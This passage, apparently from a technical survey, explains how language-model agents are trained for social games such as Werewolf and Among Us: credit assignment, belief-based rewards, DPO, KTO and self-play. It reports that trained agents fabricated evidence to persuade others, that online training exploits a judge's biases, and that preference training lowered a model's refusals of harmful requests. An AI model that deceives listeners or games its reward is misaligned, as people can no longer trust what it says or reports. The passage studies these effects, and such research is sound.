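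Another approach is to estimate what would have happened without the utterance. *Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, measure how much each contribution adds on average, across every order in which the contributions could be added. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses them to reward single utterances in SOTOPIA. Calculating them exactly for 20 utterances requires a result for every subset, and there are more than a million subsets, so practical methods have to use a sample. Removing an utterance can also leave a strange conversation, such as one where a speaker accepts an offer that nobody made.

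### Predicting the result before and after a turn

Playouts can be replaced with a *value model*, a neural network that estimates the final result from the game so far. If the estimate rises between one of a player's turns and the next, the earlier turn gets credit. TD-Gammon used the same kind of estimate to choose its moves. According to Zhang, AgentPRM, which trains agents to use tools and browse the web, needed about an eighth as much data with a value model as with playouts.

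These credits divide the difference between the result and the first prediction among the player's turns, whereas an outcome label gives every turn the whole result. Suppose the predicted chance of winning is 0.50 before a player's first turn, 0.55 before the second and 0.45 before the third, and the player wins. If a win is worth 1, the three turns earn 0.05, −0.10 and 0.55, which add up to 0.50, the difference between the win and the first prediction.

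*Generalised advantage estimation* lets the trainer decide how far to trust the value model. With r<sub>t</sub> for any reward received on turn t and V<sub>t</sub> for the predicted result, it first calculates

δ<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γV<sub>t+1</sub> − V<sub>t</sub>,

where γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. It then adds up the present and future changes with shrinking weights:

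A<sub>t</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + γλδ<sub>t+1</sub> + (γλ)²δ<sub>t+2</sub> + …

With λ = 0, a turn's advantage depends only on the next prediction, so any error in the value model directly affects the label. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the advantage is the actual result minus the prediction, so all the luck in the rest of the game affects the label again. Trainers usually choose a λ between 0 and 1.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, applies this calculation to every token. In a long conversation, thousands of tokens lie between an early remark and the result, so the advantages become very noisy. *One Model, All Roles* therefore does the calculation twice.

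1. **Between turns.** Each turn counts as a single step. Its predicted value is the value model's estimate at the turn's last token. The game's result is the reward for the final turn, and the formula passes it back to give every turn an advantage.
2. **Within each turn.** The turn's advantage becomes a reward that arrives at the end of that turn. The formula then runs again over the turn's tokens, so tokens in the same speech can get different credit.

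Using the *last* token changes the starting point of the calculation. The usual starting point is the prediction made before the player acts. By the last token, the value model has processed nearly the whole utterance, so its prediction already reflects the utterance's effect. The invented game below uses the same predictions as before and adds an estimate after each speech. The credits assume γ = 1 and λ = 0.

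| Turn | Prediction before speaking | Prediction after speaking | Credit using the predictions before speaking | Credit using the predictions after speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | +0.55 | +0.30 |

The second speech reduced the predicted chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.40. Predictions made before speaking give it negative credit, but those made after speaking give it +0.30, because the measurement starts after the drop and includes the recovery that followed. The second stage may correct some of this, but the study's main results include no comparison with ordinary PPO. A trainer who copies the method should use the prediction just before the speech, or at least test both versions.

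The trained model raised the werewolves' win rate in Werewolf from about 55% to 72%. In SOTOPIA conversations with an untrained model, it also scored higher than the agent from Sotopia-RL. Training on whole conversations with a value model may therefore work better than training on a judge's labels for single utterances. But GPT-5 both supplied the training rewards and scored the comparison, which gave the new model an advantage.

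A value model is another large network to train, and its early predictions are poor. It also has to evaluate positions that were rare in its training data, especially when the agent's play keeps changing. One remedy is to give it information that the agent lacks, such as the players' true roles. SWEET-RL, also in Zhang's survey, trains such a privileged value model and discards it afterwards, so the finished agent doesn't depend on the hidden information.

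### Adding up the rewards still to come

Some games give rewards during play, so a trainer can label turns without a value model. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. In the small version, both players receive a point for each card that either of them plays successfully, up to four.

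The method credits each turn with the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. It then subtracts the average of these sums for the same seat in the batch.

Suppose the rewards at a player's four turns are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The sums from each turn onwards are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the average for that seat is 1.2, the advantages are 0.8, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The first turn gets credit for both points, which makes sense if it was a hint that led to them. The last turn earned a point but gets a negative advantage, because little of the game was left. Like subtracting any fixed baseline, this doesn't bias the training updates on average, but it does add noise. A separate average for each turn number would reduce the noise.

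Yuan and colleagues add up the rewards first and then subtract the average once. An earlier method subtracts the average from every reward before adding up the results, so the total depends on how many turns are left. If the average reward is 0.5, every additional turn without a point lowers the total by another 0.5.

The method can't divide a result that arrives only at the end of a game among the turns that led to it. In tic-tac-toe, every turn of a won game has the same sum of rewards, apart from small rewards for short and correctly formatted answers.

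The tests only partly reflect this. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with giving every turn the whole game's total reward. In small Hanabi, where rewards arrive during play, their method raised the score of the model trained on that game from 53.2 to 55.6. The model trained on tic-tac-toe improved at that game from 24.2 to 32.1 when moving second, although the method hardly distinguishes between tic-tac-toe moves. But the same model fell from 28.4 to 3.4 at poker when moving second, and the model trained on poker fell from 92.5 to 79.0 at that game when moving first. These results are too mixed to support Yuan and colleagues' claim that the turn-level method is essential.

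A Werewolf trainer could add rewards during the game by giving the village a point whenever it removes a werewolf. An early speech would then get credit for every later removal, whether or not it contributed.

### Measuring the effect on the listeners

A speech in Werewolf can affect the result only through the people who hear it, so its effect on them should be a more direct measure than who won. Ye and colleagues measured this effect using the votes at the end of the day, but those votes reflect the whole discussion. Asking listeners for their opinions after every message can separate the effect of one speech from that of another.

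In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) labelled turns one by one in a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes on whom to eject.

After every message, the program prompts each surviving crewmate to say whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives to the true imposter. A crewmate's reward for a message is the change in the sum of these probabilities. If the probabilities from three crewmates change from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the reward is 0.5. For an imposter's message, the reward is the same change with its sign reversed.

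A message that repeats what everyone already believes gets no reward. The rewards for a whole discussion add up to the total change in belief, just as the credits from a value model add up to the difference between the result and the model's initial prediction. A player therefore can't collect extra reward by confusing the others and then correcting the confusion.

A good message changes nothing unless the listeners can learn from it, so Sarkar and colleagues also trained the crewmates to predict the imposter from the discussion so far. This training needs no judge because the game program already stores the imposter's identity.

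The untrained model won less than 20% of its games. Training on wins, losses and completed tasks raised the win rate considerably, and adding the listening and speaking rewards then doubled it. The outcome-trained crewmates couldn't identify the imposter. Even when they started from a model that could, they soon lost the skill and voted for everyone with equal probability, as we would expect from noisy outcome labels.

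Most of the improvement came from training the models to listen, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The models already tended to share their suspicions, and those messages became more useful as the models got better at listening. A trainer with limited time should therefore start with the prediction task, which trains listening, because it is simpler and has a known answer.

In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to influence only the player who speaks next. The title refers to a type of game in economics where a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. Their method labels an utterance in four steps.

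1. A large commercial model plays the current speaker. It writes a draft utterance, three replies that it would like to hear from the next player, and three that it would not.
2. A smaller model, which is the one in training, rewrites the draft in eight different ways.
3. A frozen 72-billion-parameter model takes the place of the next player. For each version, it calculates how probable each of the six replies would be.
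4. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the three wanted replies, minus the same sum for the unwanted ones.

If one version doubles the probability of every wanted reply and halves that of every unwanted one, its reward is higher by 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2. The method needs no playouts, because the frozen model only scores six short texts. Training on 4,000 turns took about 50 hours on four graphics processors.

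In seven-player Werewolf, the village won 52% of 50 games when every village player used the trained model to rewrite its speeches, compared with 18% without rewriting. When the werewolves used it, their win rate rose from 80% to 88%, which could easily be chance. When an untrained commercial model rewrote the village's speeches, the village's win rate rose only to 22%, so most of the village's gain came from training.

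The gains were smaller in 500 games with mixed tables. The rewriting model raised a simple agent's overall win rate from 35.0% to 39.7% and a stronger agent's from 38.6% to 44.7%. Influence probably helps more when teammates all use the same model and respond to the same kind of appeal. In games with 16 volunteers, the best agent won 44.1%, compared with 41.3% for the same agent without rewriting and 40.0% for the humans, but there were too few games to settle whether the method works on people.

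### Whether influence is the same as quality

Suppose a villager wrongly believes that Player 3 is a werewolf and persuades everyone to agree. The Stackelberg method would reward the speech because the next player replied as the speaker wanted. In Among Us, a similar speech would earn a negative reward because it would lower the listeners' suspicion of the true imposter. Influence is a reasonable measure of a speech's quality only if it leads listeners towards something that helps the speaker's side.

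Speakers can earn even the reward for true beliefs by making false statements, because the label depends only on what the listeners end up believing. Sarkar and colleagues found that their crewmates often made up evidence to get the real imposter ejected.

Some good turns also have no immediate effect. A question may matter only once somebody answers it, and a werewolf may do best with a speech that nobody remembers. The Stackelberg method measures only the next speaker's response, and that speaker may be an opponent who is unlikely to admit being convinced. The method can also reward style. Its utterances grew longer during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was a way to fit in more persuasive detail.

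The results depend heavily on who the listeners are. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and eject whoever spoke. This convention worked almost perfectly against an imposter that hadn't learned it. Keeping one crewmate's weights fixed stopped the convention from forming.

Measuring movement towards the truth requires a known answer, which a negotiation doesn't have. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reward turns without one, for agents that search for information. The method runs the agent several times on the same question and groups the final answers by meaning. It rewards each turn for raising the probability of the answer group that its run ended in, with more weight for groups that are common and that the retrieved evidence supports. On seven sets of search questions, this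 did better than other methods that need no answer key. But several runs can agree on a wrong answer, and in a negotiation they could also agree on a bad deal.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the extra work for one game with 20 turns to label. It assumes eight listeners.

| Method | Extra work per game | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Almost none | Votes and other actions with clear effects | Rewarding what is easy to check |
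| Judge | One or a few long readings | Negotiation and open conversation | Training the model to the judge's taste |
| Listeners' beliefs | 160 short questions | Speeches about a hidden fact | Rewarding persuasion by any means |
| Value model | 20 predictions, plus the cost of training it | Large reinforcement learning runs | Errors in unfamiliar positions |
| Replays | 4,000 playouts | Checking the other labels | Cost, and luck in the hidden roles |

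The methods can't yet be ranked by quality. The studies use different models, games and budgets, so Zhang declines to compare their scores. Zhang examined a subset of 42 papers in detail and found that only ten reported repeating a training run, so many of the published gains could be partly luck. Nobody has systematically tested whether it is better to use a fixed budget on more games with crude labels or fewer games with precise ones. Zhang expects precise labels to help more as games get longer, which seems likely because a single result quickly gives less evidence about each turn as the number of turns grows.

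For a game like Werewolf, a sensible starting point is to label votes and night actions with rules, and speeches by how they change the listeners' beliefs. The game program records the true roles, so neither method needs a judge. A judge can then check speeches for false statements about public events, which the changes in belief would not reveal. For a negotiation, it is better to use a judge that reads the whole conversation, and preferably a different model to evaluate the finished agent. A value model is worthwhile when the trainer plans to play tens of thousands of games anyway.

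Replays take too much compute for routine labelling, but they are the best way to test labels from a method that needs less. The trainer could take 200 turns marked desirable and 200 marked unacceptable, restore the game before each one, and play on from there ten times with the original turn and ten times with a fresh one from the model. This takes 8,000 playouts, the same number as labelling two games by replay, and measures the average effect of each group of turns with a standard error of under two percentage points. If the turns marked desirable do no better than the fresh ones, the trainer should fix the labels before training on them.

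## Training the model on the labels

Once the examples are labelled, an optimisation program changes the model's weights to lower a *loss*, a number calculated from the model's probabilities. The choice of loss determines how much each example affects training and whether the bad examples are used at all.

In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y is the response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that response. π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it. For instance, if a Seer knows that Player 7 is a werewolf, voting for Player 7 is the good example and abstaining is the bad one.

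### Copying the good examples

Filtered imitation uses only the good example. Its loss is

loss = −log π(y|x).

The loss is 0.92 if the model votes for Player 7 with probability 40%, and 0.22 if the probability is 80%. The loss doesn't include the abstention, which becomes rarer only because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. Every other response also becomes rarer, including good ones missing from the data. The method is hard to break, because the loss can't fall below zero and the method only promotes responses that a player actually gave.

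### Comparing two responses

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt. It measures how far training has moved each one with the log-ratio

r = log [π(y|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x)],

and its loss depends on the difference between the two:

loss = −log σ(β × [r<sub>good</sub> − r<sub>bad</sub>]).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the trainer chooses. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model before the loss levels off.

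Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of voting for Player 7 and halves the probability of abstaining, the log-ratios become 0.69 and −0.69, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

Games seldom provide such pairs, and Ye and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing KTO over DPO. Their argument is strong for speeches, because nobody knows how listeners would have reacted to a speech the player didn't give. It is weaker for votes, because the game program records who the werewolves are. A trainer can therefore label an abstention the player didn't choose and pair it with the player's real vote.

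### Marking single responses

KTO needs no pairs. It compares each response with a reference point z<sub>0</sub>, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model in general. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the loss separately for the two marks:

desirable: loss = λ<sub>D</sub> × [1 − σ(β(r − z<sub>0</sub>))]

unacceptable: loss = λ<sub>U</sub> × [1 − σ(β(z<sub>0</sub> − r))]

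The log-ratio r is the same as in DPO, and λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> weight the desirable and undesirable responses. Training reduces the loss by raising r above z<sub>0</sub> for desirable responses and lowering it below z<sub>0</sub> for undesirable ones.

In theory, z<sub>0</sub> is the average log-ratio of the responses the current model would write (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models). Writing new responses at every step would be slow, so the program estimates z<sub>0</sub> from mismatched examples. It takes a speech from one game, places it after the prompt from another, and calculates the log-ratio. It averages these log-ratios over a small batch and uses zero if the average is negative.

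The reference point, z<sub>0</sub>, discourages the model from making a phrase more likely regardless of context. Suppose the model has become more likely to say "Vote with me today" in every situation. The log-ratio of a good speech containing that phrase might rise from 10 to 15, but if z<sub>0</sub> also rises from 2 to 7, the loss stays the same. To lower the loss, the model has to learn when the phrase fits. In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, removing z<sub>0</sub> lowered scores by 4.0 points on a set of school mathematics problems and by 3.6 points on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

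A trainer can set z<sub>0</sub> to zero if the model has just learned to imitate the same desirable examples, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero anyway. The Werewolf study doesn't meet this condition, since it used expert games for imitation and new games for KTO. It also put only two examples on each device at a time, the minimum for calculating z<sub>0</sub>, so the estimates may have been noisy.

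The table shows several cases with β = 0.1, λ<sub>D</sub> = 0.7 and λ<sub>U</sub> = 1.0. The reference point is 0 before training and 2 later. A log-ratio of 10 is normal for a 100-token speech, because it means each token has become about 10% more probable. The last column shows how strongly the example pulls on r, compared with its pull at the start of training.

| Example | r | Loss | Strength of the pull |
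|---|---|---|---|
| Good speech, before training | 0 | 0.35 | 100% |
| Bad speech, before training | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Good speech, later | 10 | 0.22 | 86% |
| Bad speech, later | −8 | 0.27 | 79% |
| Good speech, already much more probable | 40 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Speech marked good, but now very improbable | −40 | 0.69 | 6% |

The example in the last row has almost no effect on KTO's update, although its loss is the highest. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a protection against wrong labels, because a response that the rest of the data has made improbable may have been marked desirable by mistake. The same feature can keep the model from learning from examples that are correctly labelled but hard, and in that case they suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. The protection is also absent at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and a blunder from a won game gets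 as much weight as a brilliant move.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested KTO on data without pairs. They used DPO and KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a collection of chat responses, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those in the collection. The model's answers won 60.0% of the time after DPO and 65.2% after KTO on all the responses. They won 63.1% after KTO on one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the last result shows that KTO works without pairs but not that it beats DPO. The experiment used single replies to users rather than turns in a game.

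### Setting the two weights

If n<sub>D</sub> and n<sub>U</sub> are the numbers of desirable and unacceptable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing weights so that

(λ<sub>D</sub> × n<sub>D</sub>) / (λ<sub>U</sub> × n<sub>U</sub>) lies between 1 and 1.5.

In the Werewolf study, 12,000 desirable examples weighted at 0.7 and 8,000 unacceptable ones weighted at 1.0 give a ratio of 1.05, near the bottom of the range. The default weights of 1 would have given 1.5, so the study's weights put more emphasis on avoiding bad turns. That seems reasonable for a game in which one bad vote can remove the Seer. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 when avoiding harm matters more than doing well. They found their range by experiment on chat and reasoning tasks, so a different range may work better for games.

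A little algebra shows what the weights do. Suppose a certain choice gets a desirable mark a share q of the time. The two branches of the loss are equally steep at any given r, so the average push on the choice is proportional to

q × λ<sub>D</sub> − (1 − q) × λ<sub>U</sub>.

Training pushes a choice's probability up if q, the share of its examples marked desirable, is greater than λ<sub>U</sub> / (λ<sub>D</sub> + λ<sub>U</sub>). With weights of 0.7 and 1.0, this threshold is 59%, just under the 60% of all examples that were desirable. When the ratio is 1, the threshold equals the overall share of desirable examples. Balanced weights therefore work like a baseline, because training then raises the probability of choices that are marked desirable more often than average.

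This matters most when one mark is much more common than the other. Suppose a player wins 30% of its games, and labelling by outcome gives 3,000 desirable turns and 7,000 unacceptable ones. With both weights at 1, the threshold is 50%, so training pushes down a choice that wins 40% of the time, even though that is well above the player's average. Setting λ<sub>D</sub> in the advised range, here 2.33 to 3.5, lowers the threshold to between 30% and 22%.

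Badly chosen weights can greatly reduce a model's performance. In one experiment with equal numbers of good and bad examples, halving λ<sub>D</sub> lowered a reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it lowered a mathematics score from 53.5 to 43.0.

### Learning from fresh games

A policy gradient method plays new games with the current model and multiplies each response's log-probability by its advantage A:

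loss = −A × log π(y|x).

If the vote for Player 7 has an advantage of 0.6 and the abstention has an advantage of −1.4, training makes the vote more probable and the abstention less probable, and it weights the abstention more than twice as heavily. Training therefore takes the size of the result into account, whereas KTO's two labels record only whether the result was good or bad.

SPIRAL adds up this loss over all of a player's turns and uses each batch of games only for the update that follows. Fresh games limit how hard the model gets pushed away from a bad response, because the response appears less often as the model learns to avoid it. Once the Seer's abstentions fall from 20% of its votes to 1%, only one vote in 100 supplies a bad example. In a stored dataset, the abstentions would be as common on the last pass as on the first. Training on them could also lower the loss without limit,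 because with A = −1 the loss equals log π(y|x), which keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play, their method, with the simplest method related to filtered imitation, which is training the model to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model. Across eight reasoning tests, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0% before training, 39.7% after copying the games and 44.5% after self-play. Self-play added both bad examples and fresh data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

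### What bad examples add

Suppose the Seer has a 40% chance of voting for Player 7, a 20% chance of abstaining and a 40% chance of voting for an innocent player. The table shows one large training step in a simplified model that can adjust the three options independently.

| Training | Player 7 | Abstain | Innocent player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Raise the good vote | 62.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
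| Lower the abstention | 46.5% | 7.0% | 46.5% |
| Both | 69.7% | 4.7% | 25.6% |

Bad examples work best alongside good examples for similar situations, because a bad example shows which action to avoid but not which to take instead. For instance, training the model only to abstain less makes the wrong vote more probable by the same amount as the right one.

The best evidence that bad examples help multi-turn agents comes from *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026). The method starts from an expert's records. At each step, the model in training proposes up to four actions, and the program discards any equivalent to the expert's. The most probable remaining action becomes the bad half of a DPO pair, with the expert's action as the good half. On a test of handling retail customers' requests over many turns, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 41.4% of tasks. The same model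 succeeded in only 23.8% when trained to copy the expert's actions without the bad examples, although both versions used expert data rewritten in several formats.

The method treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. That is usually fair when the agent has to look up a particular order. But in Werewolf, a Seer can reveal a werewolf in many good ways, and most of them would count as mistakes because the expert said something else.

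### How pushing down can misfire

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the good response's log-probability falls from −10 to −15 and the bad one's falls from −12 to −25. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, although the good response is now about 150 times less likely. The lost probability has moved to responses that are not in the data.

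Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of harmful requests to other responses. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability shifted from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

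The effect is strongest when the model represents the two responses in similar ways. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so making one less probable also makes the other less probable. Razin and colleagues measured this similarity and removed the most similar pairs from the data, which prevented the loss of refusals. Removing these pairs also worked better than adding an imitation loss for the preferred responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses became less probable on test prompts as well as training prompts, and also points to similar pairs as an important cause.

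The two speeches in a training pair are often very similar. A speech that correctly reports checking Player 7 and one that misreports the check as Player 9 may share every other word, including "I am the Seer". Lowering the probability of the false speech could therefore make the model less likely to claim the role at all.

Even when the two responses in a pair are dissimilar, training can lower the probability of the good one. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises a response's probability only if the response wins its comparisons more often than the model's current log-ratios predict, and lowers it if the response wins less often.

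KTO makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the example with log-probabilities of −15 and −25, if both weights are 1 and z<sub>0</sub> is 0, the loss on the good response rises from 0.50 to 0.62, but the loss on the bad one falls from 0.50 to 0.21, so the total loss still falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that both kinds of response become less probable if the *learning rate*, the size of each update, is too high. They recommend starting at 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, with a higher rate for larger models and a lower one for smaller ones. The Werewolf study used a lower rate of 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. During training, the average log-ratio of the desirable examples should stay level or rise. If it falls, the trainer should stop and lower the rate.

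An imitation loss can still be worth adding, despite the result of Razin and colleagues. Chen and Yuille first trained their model to imitate the expert, then kept an imitation term in the loss while training on pairs. On a test of using software tools, their smallest model scored 90.9% with the imitation term and 72.5% without it. Without the initial imitation training, it scored zero because it drifted into output that the program couldn't parse as an action.

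### Old and borrowed games

Reusing old games saves time, because playing games takes much longer than training on them. But examples from an older version of the model or from another model become *stale* as the model changes. Some describe positions that the model no longer reaches. For example, a Seer that has learned to reveal a werewolf on the first day learns little from examples of Seers who are still hiding their role on the third. It needs examples of what to do on the second night, when the werewolves know whom to attack, and the old games may contain few of those. Other examples lower the probability of mistakes that the current model wouldn't make.

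*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such mismatched data the main limitation of standard DPO. Its remedy is *online* DPO, which generates new pairs from the current model at every step, whereas *offline* training uses a fixed dataset.

SPAG, an early language-game project, trained mostly offline. Cheng and colleagues first trained two open-weight models to copy GPT-4's play in Adversarial Taboo, the secret-word game. For each model, they then had a copy play both sides for about 50,000 target words, trained the model on the stored games, and repeated the cycle twice. They used stored games because generating long conversations during training was too slow.

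For each winning player, the loss was essentially

loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> [(π(y<sub>t</sub>|x<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>old</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>|x<sub>t</sub>)) × A<sub>t</sub> − β × KL] − α × log π(ordinary text).

π<sub>old</sub> is the copy that played the games. If it gave an utterance a probability of 1% and the current model gives it 2%, the utterance counts double, because the current model would say it twice as often. This fraction corrects for changes in what the model says in a given position, but it can't supply positions that the copy never reached. The KL term penalises moving away from the copy, and the last term preserves general language ability by training on ordinary instructions and answers.

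The advantages came from a fixed rule that gives each turn 0.8 times the credit of the next. In a three-turn win, the turns get about 26%, 33% and 41% of the credit. Cheng and colleagues left the losing player's turns out of training because negative advantages had made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability.

The table shows each model's average over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge.

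| Stage | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| After copying GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Copying, then ordinary instructions only | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Copying, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Copying, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Each round also raised the win rate against GPT-4. But the self-play rounds included the ordinary instructions, so the third row is the fairest comparison. Compared with that row, three rounds of self-play added 1.4 points for one model and 1.0 for the other, a small gain for about 150,000 games.

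A year later, Liu and colleagues' SPIRAL switched to new games for every update, played in parallel by many copies of the current model. It also kept the losers' turns, with a separate baseline for each seat to steady the training. Nobody has run SPAG and SPIRAL on the same model and game, so we can't tell from their scores how much the new games contributed.

### How fresh the data needs to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the freshness of the responses used to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. They changed only how often the program that generates the responses received the latest weights. They also tested *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several responses to one prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

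| Training | Mathematics test | Win rate on everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, offline | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9% | not tested |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new weights every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline training was clearly worse, but refreshing the data occasionally worked about as well as refreshing it constantly. For games, this would let a trainer play a large batch in parallel, train for 10 or 100 updates, and then play another batch. But the tasks were single replies, and in a long game a small change in the opening can lead to a very different ending, so the games may become stale after fewer updates.

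Chen and Yuille compared the methods on multi-turn tasks. The table gives success rates on the retail test and their variation across three runs. The third row gives the results for DPO on pairs of whole trajectories.

| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 18.0% ± 2.0 | 20.4% ± 2.1 | 21.7% ± 2.2 |
| GRPO, online | 32.1% ± 1.9 | 35.4% ± 1.8 | 40.0% ± 2.5 |
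| DPO, whole trajectories | 28.5% ± 2.2 | 32.6% ± 1.9 | 20.9% ± 11.8 |
| DPO, single steps | 35.2% ± 1.6 | 38.5% ± 1.4 | 41.4% ± 3.5 |

DPO on single steps matched online training without playing through any new conversations. Each update took 1.6 times as long as in plain copying, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, though the 1.6 may leave out the time spent sampling the model's mistakes. The method resamples those mistakes from the current model several times, so it isn't wholly offline, but its positions all come from the expert's records. Chen and Yuille accept that it can't learn from situations that only the model's own behaviour creates, and they expect online training to keep its advantage where the expert data leave gaps. An opponent who adapts creates far more of these situations than a simulated customer does.

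With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task if all the sampled attempts succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. It would likewise learn nothing from a deal that one side wins in every replay.

Fresh data can even do harm when the labels come from a flawed judge. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a model's average on Danish language tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to online training letting the model keep finding and exploiting the judge's biases, whereas offline training uses the judge only once, to label a fixed set of responses. Game results are safer because the rules decide them. When a language model grades speeches, it may be better to refresh the data only occasionally and check the judge each time.

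### Which method fits

| Method | Fits when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | The model can't yet play properly, or the trainer has a few good games and little computing power | Learns nothing from mistakes |
| DPO | The trainer can label two clearly different responses to the same prompt, as with votes, or has expert records | Good responses become less probable along with bad ones |
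| KTO | Each position occurs once and the labels are marks on single turns, as with speeches | Badly balanced weights, and stale examples after many passes |
| Policy gradient | The trainer can play new games throughout training and the results are reliable | High cost, and unstable training without a good baseline |

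## When the model's own play decides what it learns from

Unlike a model trained on a fixed dataset, a model that trains on its own games changes the data it learns from. Its play determines which positions come up, training on the labels for those positions changes its play, and the new play determines the next batch of games. A habit that takes hold therefore appears in more and more of the games, and a strategy the model stops using disappears from new ones.

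Playing more games averages out noise in the labels, but it may not fix this problem. The training data includes only games produced by the model's own play, and the usual measure of progress, its score against copies of itself, comes from those same games.

### Strategies that never come up

Suppose a werewolf could look innocent by accusing a fellow werewolf, but the model tries this in only 0.1% of its games. The chance that a round of 500 games contains no example is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%, and in those rounds the trick gets no label. Filtered imitation keeps only winning games, so if the trick wins 60% of the time, the chance that a round adds at least one example of it to the training set is about 26%.

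Ten such rounds would contain about five examples if the trick stayed at 0.1%. But in every round without an example, training raises the probability of what the model did instead, so the trick tends to get rarer.

A huge number of games doesn't guarantee full coverage either. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, had learned from self-play that took more than 15,000 GPU-days. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It won by getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones, and it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

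Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and fix the weaknesses that are easy to discover. Other weaknesses can remain because copies of a program rarely steer each other into the positions that would expose them. The win rate in self-play doesn't reveal these weaknesses, since both sides share them.

A trainer can look for such gaps by training an adversary against a frozen copy of the language agent and reading the games the adversary wins. Each search requires a separate training run and may find only one gap. Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After they added a fixed rule to prevent this, a new adversary found the ring attack, and that weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist it. The trainer can instead add human games, opponents with fixed styles, or games that start from rare positions, which takes less computing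 but requires guessing what is missing.

### How selection uses up variety

In the Deal or No Deal experiments, dialogues under mixed scoring grew shorter over the rounds and their vocabulary shrank, while dialogues under shared scoring grew much longer and their vocabulary held steady or grew. Liao and colleagues suggest that players with a shared score gain by telling each other everything, and the models often stated the exact value of each item. Under mixed scoring, long arguments were more likely to end without a deal, so the filter may have removed them.

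Some narrowing is the price of any improvement by selection. If a model copies its won games perfectly, the formula for copying winners gives a new average win rate of

new W = W + V / W,

where V is the variance of the win rates among the choices the model makes, weighted by how often it makes each one. In the earlier example, where two equally common choices win 60% and 40% of the time, V is 0.01 and the first round adds 0.01 / 0.5, or two percentage points. By the sixth round, when the better choice already dominates, the gain is only 0.7 points. Each round of improvement uses up some of the variety that made it possible.

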